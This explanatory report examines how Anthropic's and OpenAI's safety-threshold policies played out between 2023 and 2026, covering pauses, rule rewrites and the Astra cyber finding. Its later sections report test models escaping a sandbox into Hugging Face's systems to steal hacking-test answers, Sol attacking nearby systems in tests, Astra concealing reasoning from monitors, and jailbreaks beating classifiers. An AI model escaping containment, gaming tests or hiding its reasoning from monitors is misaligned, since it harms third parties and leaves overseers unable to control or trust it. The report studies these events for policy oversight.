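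The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2, which covered the models of the time, and for ASL-3. It left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be able to do. The company promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level.

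Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception for an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the company's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless stopped, and AI would help to stop it. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It promised that if it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

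Anthropic's promise to pause became easier to escape well before the company removed it, because careless competitors are far more common than imminent global catastrophes. But the escape clause was in a footnote, and many people kept treating the promise as unconditional.

In October 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had broken small parts of the first version. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval to six months, because rushing makes the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but the company gave itself an easier deadline after missing one, and it seems to have faced very few consequences.

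### The activation of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic said it could not rule out this ability in Opus 4, as it had in every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

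In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. A gap that large made it hard to argue that the model was harmless, although a better plan does not prove that its author could carry it out. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need the new safeguards.

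Anthropic had published a plan for these safeguards seven months earlier. It would vet users who needed looser restrictions, block dangerous requests and answers as they appeared, search past conversations for threats, and respond quickly when someone found a new jailbreak. The blocking relies on classifiers, smaller AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic had tested an early version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

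To protect the model's weights, Anthropic required a second person to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make them slow to copy out and give security staff more chance to notice a theft.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement it would soon have to meet. The ASL-3 standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights for private reasons.

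Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it publicly. The old wording may have been unrealistic, since it is very hard to guard against employees with legitimate access. But Anthropic would have had little reason to change the standard that week if it already met it, so the amendment may well have spared the company a choice between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its policy. Anthropic reinterpreted its commitment in this small respect, but otherwise largely did what it had promised.

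The threshold led Anthropic to put new safeguards in place before the release. It finished them on time because it had started early. But like the other releases of 2025, this release did not test the promise to pause.

Anthropic says that the policy caused this work. It says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and that the policy made clear to a fast-growing staff that safeguards were a condition of launching a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its policy worked. The plan from October 2024 is better evidence, because Anthropic wrote it long before Opus 4 was ready and presented it as preparation for ASL-3. Anthropic might eventually have added these protections without a written policy, since other companies added similar ones in 2025, but those companies had partly modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's.

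### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would also persuade governments and competitors to act. If its tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company would add safeguards and show them the evidence. The plan mostly did not work because the tests were inconclusive.

Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models eventually passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

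A trial by the research group Active Site illustrates both problems. Between June and August 2025, it gave 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and asked them to do laboratory work similar to some of the steps in making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released several newer models, and the trial could not show how those would affect novices' performance.

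The same thing happened with AI that does AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for all models clearly more capable than the one before.

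Anthropic took precautions on its own in both cases despite this uncertainty. But a government or competitor that would rather not act can cite the same uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that its doubts left it with "a weak external case". The officials who wanted more proof before they used the word "genocide" had a similar excuse, and that proof eventually arrived.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed both the threshold that had become hard to rule out and the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It kept only the narrower promises to delay described earlier, which apply in certain competitive situations to models that can automate research.

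Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Its more demanding recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to keep governments from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a highly capable model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will strive to meet these recommendations but does not promise to do so alone.

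GovAI describes the policy change as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company behaves well, both policies might result in the same safeguards. They differ most when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because it then defaults to its starting safeguards, which are now looser.

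Anthropic added two documents to make up for some of this. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to continue. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals in areas such as security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress.

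At least some of the goals have led to work. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to find as many ways around its biological weapons classifiers as outside hackers had found in its bug bounties, which pay people to report jailbreaks. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026, about three months early, by building an automated system. Another goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which it did by April. But that goal only required Anthropic to start the projects, and it later replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

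### Why Anthropic removed the promise

Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the rewrite and defended it in a long personal post. He mainly argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, careless competitors would set the pace. He added that Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes five levels of security for model weights. It says the highest, meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have solved this problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. It had counted on governments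 to step in by the time models became this dangerous, but US politics had moved towards faster development instead.

The argument most relevant to triggers, as GovAI summarises it, is that crossing a higher threshold would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The more uncertain the tests were, the easier it would have been to avoid that declaration without anyone lying. Committing to a severe response can therefore make a company less honest about the evidence that would trigger it.

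This is a good reason to worry about a company that judges its own models, but removing the consequence is only one remedy. Anthropic could also have given the judgement to somebody who would lose nothing from a pause, as medical trials do with monitoring boards. The company argues that few outside organisations are ready for such work. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for example by promising to use them.

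### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics of the rewrite argue that Anthropic never made a commitment, because it could change the policy whenever it liked. On this view, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea at the time. If they did not, they could amend the policy, as they did in February 2026. One critic suggested that Anthropic should have said from the start that the policy described its current intentions and was not a promise about the future.

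Some of Anthropic's staff had described the policy differently. The same critic says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others say that people relied on the promise when they decided where to work. If so, Anthropic gained some of the staff and goodwill that a binding promise would bring, while remaining free to withdraw it.

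Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his writing had presented voluntary promises as a step towards regulation and had included escape clauses. His published work supports this. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. But his published work does not show what his colleagues told people in conversation. Some of them probably believed the promise was binding and said so sincerely, which would have made the claim more convincing.

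GovAI holds Anthropic partly responsible because the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds as they studied it. Their main objection had been that losing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release would not have the same effect.

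Comparing the alternatives won them over. Honouring the promise would have made Anthropic fall behind, while keeping it and using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much danger its models added. They thought it better for a company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it will not follow, and they found the Risk Reports and the Roadmap valuable. They still have doubts about trust because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to black out in its reports, and because other companies might copy the retreat without the new documents.

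This verdict depends on the belief that Anthropic would not have paused, which Williams and Freund say they already held. A promise that a company will certainly break is worth little, but one that raises the chance of a pause from, say, 5% to 20% could be worth retaining even though the company would probably break it. Removing such a promise would make the company more candid but less safe, and whether to remove it would depend on how much outsiders can do with the candour.

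### The versions after February 2026

Anthropic has amended the new policy several times, and no later version restores the general promise to pause. The table lists the changes that matter most for triggers.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the exception to competitors' conduct and allowed more time between tests |
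| 2.1 | March 2025 | Set two separate thresholds for automated research and added one for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the general promise to pause and added Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that it remained free to pause |
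| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| July revision | July 2026 | Clarified again what counts as AI doubling the rate of progress |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the revised thresholds, along with changes to how the company redacts its reports and has them reviewed. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that report was still the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November. By then, the company had already announced elsewhere that it had met the threshold for automated research.

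In documents filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

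The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not believe met the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. As Zinner explains, these findings do not contradict the announcement to investors, because Anthropic can also meet the threshold through its overall rate of progress. It may count a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

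The decision was close. In August Anthropic had reported that progress was faster, but by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With evidence like this, a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have continued for months to say that it had not reached it.

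Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before its measurements clearly showed it, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's theory. Because the consequences had become milder, the company found the declaration easier to make, as Powell had with Darfur. The declaration is therefore little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a threshold with harsher consequences.

The law may matter more here than the policy. A company that sells shares can be sued for hiding important facts from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The change in wording over two weeks looks more like lawyers refining a disclosure than a safety team issuing a warning, though both may have been involved.

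Anthropic's policy requires some measures once the threshold is met. The company plans to record all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for signs of sabotage or theft, by people or by models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and publish its progress, subject to outside review. It is less clear whether Anthropic had to delay anything, because its promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

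### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the best known, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. The main purpose of the delay was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

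The other delays had no stated length. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, because it "found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. These details come from Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, whose headline and opening treat the release pause and the training delay as a single delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with the training delay, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause.

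In the terms used here, Anthropic announced a release delay and a partial pause. It did not announce a full halt, and research continued.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models while one training run is delayed.

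Lifland expects more from a smaller-sounding measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. His figures come from an uncertain forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound, because a waiting period slows every round in which one model helps to build the next, while postponing a single run slows progress only once.

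A six-week pause in pretraining might not delay anything. Readers who commented on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought such a deception would be serious enough that an employee would probably expose it. This offers some protection, but only if employees know what the schedule would have been without the pause and are willing to speak out.

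The evidence for the release pause is different because customers can see whether a company launches a new model, though not whether it had one ready.

### Delaying without a rule

Anthropic made these delays after it had given up its promise to make them. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Amodei can also cite the four months that Anthropic held back its model Mythos, as *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

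The delays also weaken the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. Anthropic thought it could delay for six weeks while competitors carried on, but it was in an unusually comfortable position. It was profitable and had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and it had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. A rule matters most when it is hard for a company to follow, and Anthropic's choice in November provides little evidence about what would happen then.

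The company's actions resemble an if-then commitment in some respects. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation of models, found that it did not meet the standard, and delayed training until it could. But Anthropic set the condition shortly before applying it, so it could choose a standard that it expected to meet in about six weeks.

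The old policy would probably have required much more. Version 2.2 had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which GovAI notes Anthropic defined as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic declared roughly this threshold met on 10 November. At that level, the old policy required ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop governments from stealing the weights. If Anthropic had kept that policy and lacked such security, it would have had to pause for an unknown period unless it invoked the clause about competitors.

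The old rule might have produced a longer pause. Anthropic might also have declared that a factor of 1.97 was below 2 and trained the model in November as planned. If Karnofsky is right about the company's incentives, the second outcome is more likely, and the discretionary delay achieved more than the rule would have. Nobody can test this, and the people best placed to guess are those whose incentives are in question.

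Competitors have little reason to match a delay that they expect to end in January. Amodei hopes to influence them through new recruits instead. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for practices that are easy to copy. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also pulling its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence, so the benefit of its good example has to outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

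Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe and has no test or date attached, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

The January deadline is easier to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development that month. If Anthropic resumes pretraining, outsiders will be able to judge whether its safeguards caught up or it ran out of patience only if it publishes the standard it set and evidence that it met that standard.

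## OpenAI's response when its models reached its own thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI still had a general promise to pause, which Anthropic no longer had when it delayed its next model in November. OpenAI paused some work, continued the rest, and released Astra less than four weeks after the finding. Whether it kept its promise depends on how one reads a few lines of its Preparedness Framework.

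### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI requires a model at the High level for hacking to have protection from theft, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment (unintended behavior by the model itself) before large-scale internal use. It does not list misalignment safeguards for models that are High only for biological weapons.

The High standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls this standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance is enough.

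OpenAI's promise about Critical models differs between passages. The main text requires sufficient safeguards during development, and the table of thresholds adds the rule to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified a standard for those safeguards. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, another passage requires extra safeguards during development but does not mention a halt.

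Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group and accept whatever risk remains, although the board can reverse him. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework therefore guarantees less than it appears to.

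Critics immediately objected to the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune in April 2025 that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies would downgrade particular risks just as their models approached them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company was quietly reducing its commitments, but he was glad it had updated the document at all.

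### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. But the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's early-warning tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Because it could not rule that level out, it applied the safeguards against misuse.

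This classification was cautious, and the margin may have been small. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. The older model scored 87% on the web test, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, and the new one scored 90%.

OpenAI knew that its misuse safeguards had weaknesses. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that screens requests and found six jailbreaks that worked on all the sample requests. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests if the attacker could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI decided to fix these problems without delaying the release, because an attacker would still have to avoid its monitoring and account bans. It also limited access at first. According to Fortune (2026), paying users could use the model for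 ordinary programming, but OpenAI held back the full access that would let customers automate it at scale and reserved the riskiest uses for vetted security professionals.

The dispute was about the other requirement, safeguards against misalignment inside the company. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised xAI's honesty limit, complained that OpenAI had not put them in place. It argued that this violated OpenAI's own framework and therefore also SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks.

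OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. It considered the safeguards unnecessary because it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, disagreed that the wording was unclear (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

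The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the danger, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any category. That entry could apply to every such model, or only to those that are also autonomous. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but the plainer reading supports the complaint.

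Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model was autonomous. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI had required safeguards against hacking because it could not rule out the ability, but it applied a looser standard to autonomy, going without safeguards because it lacked firm evidence. The standard it used for hacking would probably have required them.

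The immediate danger may have been small. OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used the model, and this suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI checked the activity only afterwards, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report it requires. It also published its interpretation of the framework on the day of the release. Fewer people would have suspected it of fitting the rule to the product if it had clarified the framework a month earlier.

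California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. When Nolan returned to the dispute in July, she mentioned no ruling.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the week of 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They had been taking a hacking test, and they stole the answers instead of solving the problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes in about three weeks by models that OpenAI was testing.

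According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards for the test. The company believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Turning them off makes sense because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the company is then testing the model's most dangerous abilities with the fewest protections, so it relies heavily on the test environment to contain the model.

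*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the threshold would include them. The models had worked through a weekend without help, tried different approaches and combined several previously unknown flaws.

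Whether the case meets either part of OpenAI's definition is debatable. Johnston acknowledged that the attack might not have exploited the most severe kinds of flaws, and one break-in is weak evidence that a model can exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many systems. The models seem to have chosen their own strategy, but outsiders could not easily judge whether it was a new kind of attack or how well Hugging Face had protected itself.

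OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High but gave no classification for the unreleased model. A Critical finding in July would have raised the question of a halt before anyone had flagged Astra. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works.

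The incident also revived February's argument. OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for models that could both hack skillfully and work on their own for long periods, and these models had done so for days. By OpenAI's own reading, models like these needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. Outsiders could not tell from this whether OpenAI had met its High standard.

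### What the incident caused and what the threshold caused

OpenAI was already slowing down when it flagged Astra. Right after the break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, unless it could secure the work. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports.

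That same week, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced stricter security for the model and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. The people who received this warning acted on it within a day and evidently believed it.

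On 18 August, OpenAI described a larger slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. The table groups these measures by the reasons OpenAI gave.

| Measure | Main reason OpenAI gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping models from running code or using internet tools in research systems | The July incident | Work resumed piece by piece under new controls |
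| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | The July incident | Smaller-scale training continued |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | New standards for safe training, prompted by both events | OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August |
| Pause in Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical ability | Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August |
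| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools | Possible Critical ability | Still in place at release |
| Limits on Astra's advanced hacking features | Confirmed Critical ability | A small group of testers got access first |

The best-known pause is poor evidence that a written threshold can stop training. In August, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote more specifically that the two-week pause came after the incident. If the pause began soon after the July disclosure, it was nearly over by the time the company flagged Astra.

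The two causes are hard to separate completely. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. But the break-in may have made the company quicker to believe its tests of Astra, because everyone there had just seen what a weaker safeguard could lead to. Reaching a threshold might lead to less action without such an embarrassment.

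Still, the threshold itself seems to have had an effect. Because OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and applied its strictest security rules. It also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI took these steps after a test result, before Astra had harmed anyone.

OpenAI's response was also expensive. The company estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and described "great cost and delays" to its research. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary.

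Losing staff would also have hurt OpenAI. Several leaders of its safety work had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and argued that even more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, OpenAI's employees helped make the trigger binding, while customers and investors did not. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also saw the pause as a good sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports both views, notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

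### Did a partial pause satisfy a rule to halt?

On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its promise. Astra probably had Critical abilities by 7 August, since OpenAI confirmed them 25 days later. The company had not published a Critical standard and was still working out its security requirements on 18 August, so it should have halted all further development of Astra. Instead, it paused work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training.

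OpenAI can answer that the rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might have reached it. Its framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, and OpenAI added some immediately. By the time it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, it had settled on new requirements for training. On this reading, the rule never required a halt.

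The second, more lenient reading fits the wording reasonably well, but it gives OpenAI a great deal of control, because the company decides both when a model has reached Critical and when it has specified a standard. As long as it specifies the standard first, the halt never begins. If tests flag a model on day 1, and the company writes its standard by day 20 and confirms the result on day 25, it has to halt for at least 19 days under the strict reading and not at all under the lenient one.

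That would be harmless if the standard were demanding and outsiders could check it, because the rule is meant to prevent development without adequate protection. In its September announcement, OpenAI named the two dangers it had to cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, and described its safeguards against each. Readers could learn how Astra performed, but OpenAI did not publish the scores the safeguards had to reach before the model could be released.

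It is also unclear what "further development" includes. It can hardly include testing, since OpenAI had to keep testing Astra to find out how dangerous it was and to build safeguards for it. Reinforcement learning is different, because it can make a model more capable. OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced that the existing version was Critical. This step is the hardest to reconcile with a halt. OpenAI's defence is that its new safety and security requirements were in place by then.

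OpenAI also seems not to have finished the framework update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical. On 1 September it judged Astra by the old definition, and neither of its September safety announcements mentions a finished revision. OpenAI had not promised the update, but its stated expectation gave readers a reason not to worry that the Critical safeguards had not yet been written.

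OpenAI never announced that it was invoking its clause about competitors to get out of its commitments for Astra, although Anthropic already had Mythos Preview.

OpenAI probably followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. It stopped a good deal of poorly protected work and improved the protection before resuming. But "halt further development" suggests much more than a selective pause, and Nolan had described the rule as a pledge to pause model development until the company had better controls. If OpenAI meant to halt only unsafe work, it could have written that. The narrower rule would have sounded less reassuring in 2025, but outsiders could have judged the company's conduct against it more easily.

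### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was Critical was much stronger than its evidence against GPT-5.3-Codex had been. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this version too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded at both. These results would have made it hard to argue that the threshold did not apply.

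The company then had to show that it could release such a model safely. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, watched for misuse across longer conversations, and made the model stricter with users it considered risky. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI had other protections, such as request screening and staff investigations of suspicious accounts.

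OpenAI also tested for a repeat of the July incident. It gave models very hard hacking problems and left nearby systems open to attack, to see whether they would cheat. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of tests. Even if Astra made no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would matter for a model that carries out millions of tasks. The test was also based on an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen yet.

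In another test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's programming work. Its monitors raised about half as many alarms about serious misbehavior for Astra as for Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Fewer alarms could therefore mean that Astra behaves better, that it reveals less, or both.

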